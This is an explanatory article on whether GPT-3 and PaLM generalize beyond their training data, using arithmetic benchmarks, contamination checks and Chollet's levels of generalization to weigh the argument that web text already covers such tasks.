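# Do Large Language Models Generalize Broadly? GPT-3, PaLM and the Case of Arithmetic

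## What do "generalization" and "out of distribution" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. Two such models, GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (2022), could answer trivia questions, translate and add numbers, although nobody had trained them specifically for those tasks. Many people took this as a sign of broad generalization. The objection is that the web is full of translations and sums, so a model that produces them may not be going beyond what its training covered. Whether the objection holds depends on what "generalization" and "out of distribution" mean, and both terms are used loosely in everyday speech.

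OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, made GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that store what a model has learned. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A token is a chunk of text that averages about 0.7 of a word. Google announced PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, in April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) list web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and program code among the sources of that text.

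Newer models have replaced both GPT-3 and PaLM, so a failure of GPT-3 is weak evidence about what models can do today. OpenAI announced that the original GPT-3 models would be unavailable from 4 January 2024, and Google replaced PaLM with PaLM 2 in 2023 and later with Gemini. By November 2026, OpenAI's flagships were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

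### Prediction, pretraining and prompting

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a text token by token, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

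Nobody has to mark where a task begins or ends in the training text. A model is trained to predict a page of worked sums in the same way as a recipe. To predict well after "48 + 76 =", it has to favour 124, whether by recall or calculation, so it can learn tasks that no developer chose.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, that is, changing its weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and specified the task in the input. For example, a prompt could pair one of their solved arithmetic questions with a new one, "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 17 plus 25? A:", and the model's continuation counts as its answer. Giving worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Their tests typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into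 GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They called it one-shot prompting when the prompt had exactly one example, as it does here. Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction and no examples.

In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from examples or instructions in the input while the weights stay fixed. Despite the name, no one had established that the model was learning anything new. The examples might teach it a new skill, which is task learning, or only indicate which of its existing skills the user wants, which is task recognition. Brown and colleagues left the question open but thought the answer probably varied by task, since GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining but may have learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

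### The training distribution

A model's training distribution is the mix of text from which its developers draw training examples, including how often each kind of text appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes it as a weighted sum, P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₘPₘ, where each Pᵢ is one source of text and each αᵢ is the share of training examples that come from it. This notation fits GPT-3 well because Brown and colleagues published the shares. In the table below, the share by size is calculated from their token counts.

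| Source | Tokens | Share by size | Share in training | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages found through links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it rated more highly, so Wikipedia's share of the training text was about five times what its size alone would give. These sampling frequencies are part of the distribution, so doubling Wikipedia's share would change the distribution without adding any pages.

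### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

A test can differ from a training distribution in two ways, which a toy example illustrates. Suppose a small model learns addition from one million examples, each a pair of whole numbers whose sum is below 100. There are 5,050 such pairs, counting from zero and treating 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 as different. In 99% of the examples, both numbers are single digits, which is true of only 100 pairs. The remaining 1% are spread evenly over the other 4,950 pairs. So 7 + 5 appears about 9,900 times and 62 + 29 about twice.

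A test made up only of pairs like 62 + 29 changes the density. Every question could have come up in training, but the frequencies are different. If a test includes 62 + 59, it contains a question that the training process could never have produced, because the result is 121. That question lies outside the support, which *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines as the set of cases with a density above zero. An input is out of distribution, relative to a named training distribution, if that distribution never or almost never produces it. By this definition, 62 + 59 is out of distribution, and 62 + 29, which appears twice in a million, arguably is too.

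An example can be new to the model and still lie within the support of the training distribution. Each rare pair is expected to appear about twice in the million examples, so roughly 13% of them, about 650, will never appear, just by chance. The standard test in machine learning uses fresh draws from the same source as the training data, and *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls success on it out-of-sample generalization, to distinguish it from out-of-distribution generalization.

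A lookup table that only stored each pair of numbers from the training set with its answer would score about 87% on a test of the rare sums and zero on sums of 100 or more. A model can therefore score well on unusual inputs without generalizing at all, if its training set was large enough to include most of them.

Another difficulty outside the support is that the examples alone do not determine the answer. Ordinary addition and the rule "add, but never go above 99" agree on all one million examples. If a learner continues with ordinary addition, something other than those examples must have led it to do so, perhaps the design of the network or other things it has learned. *Learning to Extrapolate* therefore looks for structural conditions under which prediction outside the support is possible, and offers a method that works under stated assumptions.

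Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured both kinds of shift on data they controlled completely. They enumerated millions of formulas in one variable, with at most six operators each, and trained transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3 and PaLM) to recover a formula from 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. In the density experiment, they drew the training and test sets from the same formulas, but at different frequencies. Choosing training formulas that varied in both structure and behaviour raised the share of out-of-distribution tests solved at the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. In the support experiment, they mapped the formulas by similarity, trained models only on the central 80%, and tested them on the outlying 20%. Performance dropped by more than 30% when the formulas had an unfamiliar structure. More computing power helped,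 but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again.

The result is clear for those models, but they were trained only on formulas, and "outside" meant beyond a chosen radius on the map. The formulas beyond that radius still used the same nine operators. How far the result applies to a model trained on much of the web is a separate question.

### Why the line blurs for web text

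Voigt and colleagues could say exactly which formulas were out of distribution because they had made the training set. Almost nobody can do this for a commercial language model. Developers often keep the training text private, and even someone who had it would struggle to name an input that the web could not have produced. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in and out of distribution blurry for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by using a toy model trained from scratch on clean, machine-written children's stories. That model has seen essentially no misspellings, so a story with typos is clearly out of distribution for it.

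*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, found that a fairly high and growing share of studies claimed to test generalization without considering how their test data related to the training data. It suggests that the main cause may be the use of large, often private training collections. Even when researchers do consider the question, their evidence can be indirect. GPT-3's score on the WebQuestions dataset rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot, and Brown and colleagues suggested, based on these scores, that the questions or the style of their answers might be out of distribution for the model. If low scores are the evidence that inputs are out of distribution, then explaining the low scores by calling the inputs out of distribution is circular.

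One response is to study only changes of density, where the test inputs all fall within the support of the training data but appear with different frequencies. *Contextures* (2025), which examines how large pretrained models form their internal representations, holds that this is enough for such models. This is close to the objection about arithmetic, because it assumes that web data already covers the inputs a model will be tested on. The paper also considers generalization to another distribution extremely hard in theory and in practice, so this coverage does not guarantee good results on all of those inputs.

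Whether a question is out of distribution depends on its format as well as its content. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a test of a language model as a combination of prompts, formats and scoring rules. The sum of 48 and 76 may be common in the training data as "48 + 76" but rare in Roman numerals, so a question can have familiar content in an unfamiliar format. A model can also look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

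### Chollet's levels of generalization

Density and support describe inputs, but they don't measure how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a scale for that in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. At the bottom of the scale are systems that don't generalize at all because they face no uncertainty, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly by working through every possible game.

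Local generalization is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, given a dense enough sample of examples. Chollet's example is a program that sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many similar labelled ones. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019, the only examples Chollet knew of were living things such as humans. He added that even the most advanced AI systems of the time arguably fell short of broad generalization.

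The toy sums do not fit neatly on this scale. A rare sum below 100 requires local generalization at most, and even that label fits poorly because the definition assumes dense examples. A sum above 100 belongs to a known task but lies outside the known distribution. Getting it right takes more than local generalization, but extending one task is much less than handling a broad category of tasks.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to its developer as well. System-centric generalization concerns the first kind. Developer-aware generalization concerns the second, which stops a programmer from solving the problem in advance and presenting the solution as the machine's achievement. The programs Chollet had in mind usually contained less knowledge than their developers had, but pretraining on the web can reverse this. No one at OpenAI read the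 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, so a task may surprise the developers even though it appears thousands of times in the training data. The developers' surprise is therefore weak evidence that a language model generalizes broadly, and the training data has to be checked too.

In Chollet's account, skill at a task comes from prior knowledge that developers build in, experience in the form of training data, and the power to generalize from both. He distrusts skill as a measure because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding prior knowledge or training data, without improving the system's power to generalize. He gives the example of a table that answers each new input with the stored response for the most similar input it has seen. With unlimited training data, the table could master any video game, but its power to generalize would stay as tiny as it was at the start.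 He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

Some observers object that the standard keeps changing, because whenever a machine masters a task, somebody decides the task never needed intelligence. Chollet replies that skill is good evidence of general ability in humans because of how they acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. The same inference doesn't hold for a program that reached that strength through built-in search or millions of practice games. Chollet grants that skill is the right measure when only the task matters. Someone who needs correct sums, for example,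 has no reason to care how the machine gets them.

In November 2019, some months before GPT-3 appeared, Chollet argued that a test of generalization has to control for priors and experience and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers know beforehand. He designed ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, to meet that standard. Collections of many known tasks do not meet it, he wrote, because a system can do well on them without generalizing, for example by using knowledge gained through pretraining.

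On Chollet's account, GPT-3's correct sums measure skill, and what they show about generalization depends on what was in its 300 billion training tokens. Local generalization could produce an impressive range of abilities if the training text contained enough examples of similar tasks. Evidence of broad generalization would have to come from tasks where the text gave little or no help.

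## What did GPT-3 and PaLM do without being trained for it?

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and on several tasks of their own. They designed the new tasks, which included arithmetic, unscrambling words and using made-up words, to see how quickly the model could adapt to tasks unlikely to appear directly in its training text. These new tasks come closest to the kind of evidence Chollet asked for.

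Results on the existing datasets were uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with 64 examples. Google's T5-11B, which was fine-tuned for question answering, had scored 50.1%. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, and the previous best was 68.0%. But when it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. It also did little better than chance on most of a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another.

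Trivia scores mostly measure how much a model has retained, because the facts have to come from the training text. Arithmetic is different in principle, because someone who knows the method can work out a sum they have never seen.

### Ten tests of arithmetic

The arithmetic battery had ten tests, each with 2,000 random problems phrased as questions, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" Eight tests covered addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. The ninth covered two-digit multiplication, and the tenth combined two operations on three single-digit numbers, as in 6 + (4 × 8). An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

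Each few-shot prompt contained 50 solved problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-3 under each kind of prompting, and for the next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters.

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | 13-billion model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
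| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65 | 3.45 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.75 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.05 |
| Two operations, single digits | 9.75 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 9.95 |

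The paper's main text gives 80.2% for three-digit addition instead of 80.4%. The difference does not matter, because with 2,000 problems chance can move a score of 80% by nearly two points either way.

GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell steeply as the numbers got longer, from 80.4% on three digits to 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five. Brown and colleagues took the four- and five-digit scores as a sign of at least some capacity to generalize to longer numbers. Random guessing would almost never produce the right five-digit answer, so 9.3% needs an explanation, but a reliable method would score much higher. If GPT-3 added column by column and its only weakness was a fixed chance of a slip in each column, 80.4% on three digits would imply about 93% accuracy per column, and so about 75% on four digits and 70% on five.

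The test with two operations has only 9,000 possible problems, slightly fewer than the 10,000 possible two-digit additions, and its numbers are smaller. Yet GPT-3 solved only 21.3% of these problems, compared with every two-digit addition it was tested on. Brown and colleagues interpret the 21.3% as a sign of some robustness beyond single operations. The result also shows that being able to add two-digit numbers did not make GPT-3 able to carry out two simple steps in a row.

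Examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's scores on every test. On three-digit addition, one example nearly doubled the zero-shot score, and 50 examples raised it further. Brown and colleagues concluded that adapting to the task, or at least recognizing it, matters for getting the sums right. Still, the zero-shot scores show that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic without examples.

### The jump with size

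On nine of the ten tests in the table, GPT-3 beat the 13-billion-parameter model even when GPT-3 had no examples and the smaller model had 50. On the tenth test, which had two operations, their scores were almost equal.

OpenAI trained eight models in this series, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On TriviaQA, few-shot accuracy rose fairly steadily with size, from 7% for the smallest model to 57.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 71.2% for GPT-3. But on three-digit addition, the six smallest models all scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% and GPT-3 scored 80.4%.

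Some of this suddenness comes from the scoring, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as wrong. If each of three digits had the same independent chance of being right, accuracy on whole answers would rise from 8.4% to 80.4% when accuracy per digit rose from about 44% to 93%, which is still a large improvement but a less abrupt one.

OpenAI trained each of the eight models on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of training text does not explain the jump. A larger network might learn a better method of calculation, but it can also store more, as the trivia scores suggest, so the jump alone does not show whether GPT-3 was calculating or remembering.

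### The search for memorized sums

To check whether GPT-3 had simply memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the problems in their three-digit tests, written either in symbols ("556 + 497 =") or in words ("556 plus 497"). They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only a trivial fraction of the correct answers.

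The numbers support that conclusion for exact copies in those forms. GPT-3 solved about 1,600 of the addition problems, so even if it had memorized all 17 matches, they would account for only about 1% of its correct answers. It also did better on three-digit subtraction than on addition, although the search found fewer of the subtraction problems. The opposite would be more likely if it had relied on such copies. The search could still have missed sums written in other ways, such as in columns.

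Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers and report that it often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. For 556 plus 497, for example, dropping the carry from the units column would give 1043 instead of 1053. A person who makes this mistake is evidently calculating, and the researchers inferred the same about GPT-3. They did not publish a count of the errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's behaviour this explains.

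"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of the training data for the three-digit test problems, but not for the two-digit sums, where memorization is more plausible. A table of all 10,000 possible two-digit additions would be tiny for a model with 175 billion parameters. The perfect score on two-digit addition is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than the lower score on three-digit addition, which has a million possible problems.

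### Scrambled words

In a second set of tests, the researchers altered the letters or spacing of words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to recover the originals. They used the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters. Each few-shot prompt contained 100 examples.

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
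| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Solve an anagram with the first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Solve an anagram with only the first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse a word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues thought these tasks were too artificial to be likely in the pretraining data, though they could not be certain. GPT-3 could rarely do them without examples, so they concluded that it appeared to learn them from the prompt.

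This is more impressive because GPT-3 receives text as tokens, not individual letters. To remove stray symbols or rearrange letters, it has to use some knowledge of how tokens are spelled. Anagrams also require a kind of search, because the scrambled letters do not by themselves determine the answer.

But the zero-shot scores may understate GPT-3's starting ability. The instruction was to unscramble the letters into a word, and it was worded the same way whether the task was removing symbols or reversing letters. Without examples, nothing in the prompt described how the letters had been scrambled, so some of the improvement may have come from the examples showing what the task was. Even with a hundred examples, though, GPT-3 scored below 1% on reversal, which is the simplest of the five rules for a person to state.

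Brown and colleagues also checked these tasks for overlap with the training text. Most of the matches they inspected were palindromes or trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak", rather than real solutions to scrambled words. On the easier anagram task, they flagged 705 of the 10,000 words. GPT-3 solved 76.2% of those and 37.4% of the rest. They attributed the gap to the flagged words being easier. Whatever the reason, the score on the remaining words is close to the overall score.

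### Invented words and other unusual tasks

In the invented-word test, the researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. They wrote the first answer themselves as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the next five. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about having one that an uncle had given as a gift. Its sentence for "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, was "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but gives the new verb a plausible past tense.

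The researchers did not discard or repeat any attempts, and they judged all five sentences to be correct or at least plausible. Five sentences are too few to measure how often GPT-3 would succeed. The words were new, but their definitions described familiar kinds of things, including a vegetable, a fast car and an instrument. GPT-3 had to connect each new word to a familiar kind of object or action and then use the word in an ordinary English sentence.

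Brown and colleagues also collected 374 analogy questions of the kind American college entrance exams used before 2005. A typical question asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". They described this task as somewhat unusual compared with typical text. GPT-3 scored 65.2% few-shot and 53.7% zero-shot. College applicants had averaged 57%, and random guessing would give 20%.

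Another experiment tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. About 80 people in the United States read real articles and articles that GPT-3 had written from real headlines, each about 200 words long. They identified the source correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. GPT-3's training data did not include the real articles, but it certainly included other news writing. The result is therefore better evidence of how well GPT-3 had learned a common kind of text than of how it handled an unfamiliar task.

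### Looking for leaked test questions

Training text from the web can contain the same questions that researchers later use to test a model. This is called contamination, and it means the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to delete passages that overlapped with its test sets, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

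Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the effect afterwards. For most datasets, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training text. Then they compared GPT-3's score on the full test with its score on the unflagged items. If the second score was lower, memorization might have inflated the first.

For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the items, but most scores hardly changed. Many of the matches did not reveal an answer. In three reading-comprehension datasets, for example, the search flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage, not the questions and answers about it.

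The results on two tests, PIQA and Winograd, looked more doubtful. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, such as how to apply sealant to wood. The search flagged 29% of its items, and GPT-3's accuracy was 82.3% on the whole test but 79.3% on the unflagged part. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, but they could not prove it. For the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they found 132 of the 273 problems in the training text, though in a different format. They marked both results with an asterisk. They also dropped several language-modelling tests because the training text contained almost all of the material.

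Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the unflagged questions might happen to be easier than the flagged ones, which would hide the effect of memorization. They thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero and because small models showed the same pattern as large ones. Their analysis makes it hard to explain GPT-3's results as mostly leaked answers, but it was not designed to measure how many other examples of the same tasks the training text contained.

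### PaLM and the BIG-bench tasks

Google trained PaLM two years later with more explicit ambitions for generality. PaLM is named after Pathways, the system Google used to train it. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at Google Research, wanted Pathways to let a single model do "thousands or millions of things" and combine its existing skills to learn new tasks faster (quoted in AIwire, 2022). This aim, announced before PaLM appeared, is close to what Chollet meant by broad generalization.

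Narang and Chowdhery report that Google tested PaLM on hundreds of tasks that involved understanding or producing language. PaLM achieved the best few-shot results to date on most of them, often by a wide margin.

Much of PaLM's reputation for generality came from the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-bench), a collection of more than 200 tasks to which anyone can contribute. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BIG-bench's creators thought existing benchmarks were too narrow to reveal new and unexpected abilities in larger models. They also objected that researchers often abandoned a benchmark once models matched human scores, and that many benchmarks relied on labels from non-experts. An open collection could keep growing and let specialists write the tasks.

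PaLM surpassed average human performance on BIG-bench, according to InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022), which also mentions strong results on logical inference and explaining jokes. *Multimodal Deep Learning* states that GPT-3 and PaLM performed poorly on the benchmark compared with expert humans. These accounts are compatible, since a model can outperform the average person across a wide range of tasks and still fall well short of experts.

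An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is on individual questions. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed more than 250 studies of English language models, mostly without fine-tuning for particular tasks. They found that models of the same size and design get fairly consistent scores on broad benchmarks, but their responses to particular inputs are less predictable. Small changes in the wording of an input can lead to false or offensive text. They suggest that many weaknesses come from applying patterns in the training text too widely or too narrowly. If so, a model could have a high average score and still fail some questions that look to a person almost the same as ones it answers correctly.

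PaLM's results on BIG-bench are good evidence that it has a wide range of skills, but by themselves they are not good evidence of broad generalization in Chollet's sense. Even a difficult, unusual task written by a specialist may resemble something in the training text, since people also write logic puzzles and explain jokes on the web.

### What the researchers concluded

Narang and Chowdhery concluded that as the model grew, performance improved across tasks and new capabilities appeared. GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic is an earlier example of the same pattern. In both cases, "new" means that smaller models lacked the ability; the training text may still have contained examples of the task.

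Brown and colleagues concluded that very large language models may be an important ingredient in adaptable, general language systems, but they did not claim to have built one, and they listed reasons for doubt. GPT-3 seemed to have particular difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They also expected that making models larger and training them only to predict text would eventually run into limits.

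The GPT-3 paper suggested that the model was versatile because predicting a large enough body of text exposes a model to a broad, natural mixture of tasks that the text contains implicitly. This explanation gives some support to the objection that the web already contains the tasks.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" considers whether prompts taught GPT-3 new tasks or only cued ones it already knew. It counts unscrambling words and using invented words among the tasks most likely to have been newly learned, but does not say where arithmetic belongs. It adds that it is not even clear which skills humans learn from scratch and which they build from earlier examples.

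## Why might arithmetic not count as out of distribution?

Nobody at OpenAI set out to teach GPT-3 to add, yet it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. One explanation is that the web had already taught it. This is the coverage argument, and it has four steps:

1. Text from the web contains a great deal of arithmetic, including solved sums, tables, textbooks, receipts and explanations of how to carry.
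2. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict all of that text, so it is also training in arithmetic, although nobody chose it for that purpose.
3. The test questions are of the same kind as the arithmetic in the text, so they fall within the training distribution.
4. Correct answers therefore show generalization within the training distribution, not beyond it.

The first step is easy to support. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes searching a collection of mathematical web pages for passages resembling test problems. Many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites, which print questions with their solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* that program code and LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas, also contain numbers and operators.

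In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) provide some direct evidence for the second step. They pretrained two small models on an open recreation of the web text used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. One model got the ordinary text. For the other, they turned most numbers into words and then removed every document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". Before either model was trained specifically on arithmetic, the first was much better at predicting arithmetic problems. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with digits and signs rather than any ability to add.

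The third step is the hardest to assess, because two pieces of arithmetic can be "of the same kind" in several ways.

### Four things a model can have seen

Suppose the question is "What is 556 plus 497?" The training text might have prepared a model for it in any of these ways.

| What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact problem | 556 + 497 = 1053 |
| The written format | Other questions of the form "What is … plus …?", with answers |
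| The operation | Other additions, such as 312 + 45 = 357 |
| The procedure | "6 and 7 make 13, so write 3 and carry 1" |

A text can contain one of these without the others. For example, a receipt contains additions but doesn't explain how to do them, while a textbook can fully explain carrying with only five solved sums.

A language model's accuracy at arithmetic can depend heavily on the format of the question. Yuan and colleagues gave models 401 calculations, ranging from small sums to logarithms, and varied the text that introduced them. LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, answered 28.4% correctly when the text was the LaTeX command that opens an equation, but only 4.7% when it was the word "Calculate:". The researchers had tried LaTeX because they thought it might have appeared in the models' pretraining data. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions,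 did better with "Calculate:" (56.6%) than with the LaTeX command (43.6%). The calculations were the same each time, so a low score in one format does not show that the operation was absent from a model's training data.

A model that has learned an operation may still fail to apply it to larger numbers. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small model trained on single-digit addition and subtraction that perfectly solved problems missing from its training set, such as 5 + 7. On problems with numbers up to 19, at least one of them with two digits, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. The paper calls the success on 5 + 7 narrow extrapolation within the training domain, not generalization.

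The procedure matters most of the four for the coverage argument, because a sum can be new even when every step in it has appeared in the training text. Adding one column involves two digits and a possible carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A large collection of text could cover all of them many times while containing only a small fraction of the possible three-digit sums.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a mathematical account of this kind of combination. In their setting, a model learns single steps and never sees a complete solution. At test time it writes out a solution step by step, using the same learned predictor each time. They prove that the expected error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the expected errors on the steps, and that the constant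 doesn't grow with the number of steps. The sum can still grow, so a long calculation needs very reliable steps. What the model writes at each step must also contain everything it needs for the next one. The theorem shows how a model could solve a problem missing from its training text using only steps the text contains. It doesn't explain GPT-3's scores, because GPT-3 answered the questions directly, without written steps.

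### How many answers could GPT-3 have looked up?

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized sums, OpenAI searched its training text only for the exact problems, written in two forms. Brown and colleagues had drawn both numbers in each three-digit addition uniformly at random from 0 to 999, which gives one million possible ordered pairs. They found 17 of their 2,000 test problems in the training text, or 0.85%. If the same rate holds for all the pairs, the text contained about 8,500 of them in the searched forms. With only 17 matches, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere between about 5,000 and 14,000.

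At 80.2% accuracy, GPT-3 would solve about 802,000 of the million pairs, 94 times the 8,500. Even if it solved all 17 matched problems, it must also have solved 1,587 of the other 1,983, which is still 80%.

Even if a model that has seen 497 + 556 can also answer 556 + 497, the share of sums it could have looked up rises only to about 1.7% at most. About 20 of the 2,000 test problems should have had both numbers below 100. People are most likely to write down sums like these, so the matches may be concentrated among them, which would leave even fewer among larger numbers. For subtraction, the two matches imply that the training data contained about 1,000 of the million possible pairs, yet GPT-3 got 94.2% of the problems right.

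So GPT-3 did not get most of its answers from copies in those two forms. But this is still local rather than broad generalization in Chollet's sense, because the model was handling new instances of a familiar operation. It may be an impressive case of local generalization, because fewer than one pair in a hundred appeared in the forms searched, and the fewer sums the training text contained, the more GPT-3 had to generalize from them.

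### What the search could have missed

A search for only two written forms would miss the same numbers in reverse order or in the phrase "the sum of 556 and 497". It would also miss arithmetic in ordinary prose. For example, a diet page might list a breakfast of 420 calories, with 270 from porridge and 150 from a banana. To predict the 150 reliably, a model has to assign a high probability to the difference between 420 and 270, so the sentence works as a training example for subtraction even though it has no plus sign or equals sign.

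Hidden sums of this kind could have given GPT-3 some of its correct answers directly, but they are unlikely to explain most of them. The training data had plenty of room for them. At ten tokens each, 802,000 sums would take up about 8 million tokens, less than 0.003% of the 300 billion that OpenAI used in training. But those sums would all have to be different. If people wrote sums with numbers picked evenly at random, it would take about 1.6 million to cover 80% of the pairs, because many would be repeats. People actually favour small numbers, round numbers and common prices, so covering the test's random pairs would take far more.

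They do more to support the first step of the coverage argument. A sentence about porridge can provide practice at subtraction without containing a test problem. If such sentences are common, GPT-3 was trained on much more arithmetic than the 17 matches suggest, and its success looks more like ordinary learning from many examples.

The missed carries, which Brown and colleagues also cite as evidence against memorization, could come from a small memorized table of sums or from an imperfect attempt at the full addition method. A model that had memorized only the 100 single-digit additions, and applied them to each column separately, would miss every carry.

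But that table could not have produced GPT-3's score. Without carrying, a model can solve only sums where the units add up to 9 or less and the tens do too. Each condition holds for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so both hold for about 30% of random three-digit sums. GPT-3 solved 80%, so at least 50 percentage points must have come from the roughly 70% of sums that need a carry. It therefore got at least seven in ten of those sums right. A table of single-digit sums might still explain some of its errors.

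### In distribution does not mean memorized

The coverage argument supports the claim that the web contains arithmetic, but not that the model is repeating the web. A new problem drawn from the training distribution can be one that wasn't in the training data, like the rare sums that never came up in the toy example of a million additions.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* describes a real case and checks for memorization more thoroughly than OpenAI did. From the competition problems that a 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, the researchers took the 100 on which its repeated attempts agreed most, because they considered these most likely to be memorized. They scored the overlap between each problem and 500-character passages from the model's mathematical training pages, then read the 250 closest passages. None contained any of the problems, although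 many came from the homework-help sites. The researchers also altered twenty solved problems and compared the model's accuracy before and after, and again found little sign of memorization. The training pages contained similar worked mathematics, so the problems were arguably in distribution, but the model had apparently not seen copies of them.

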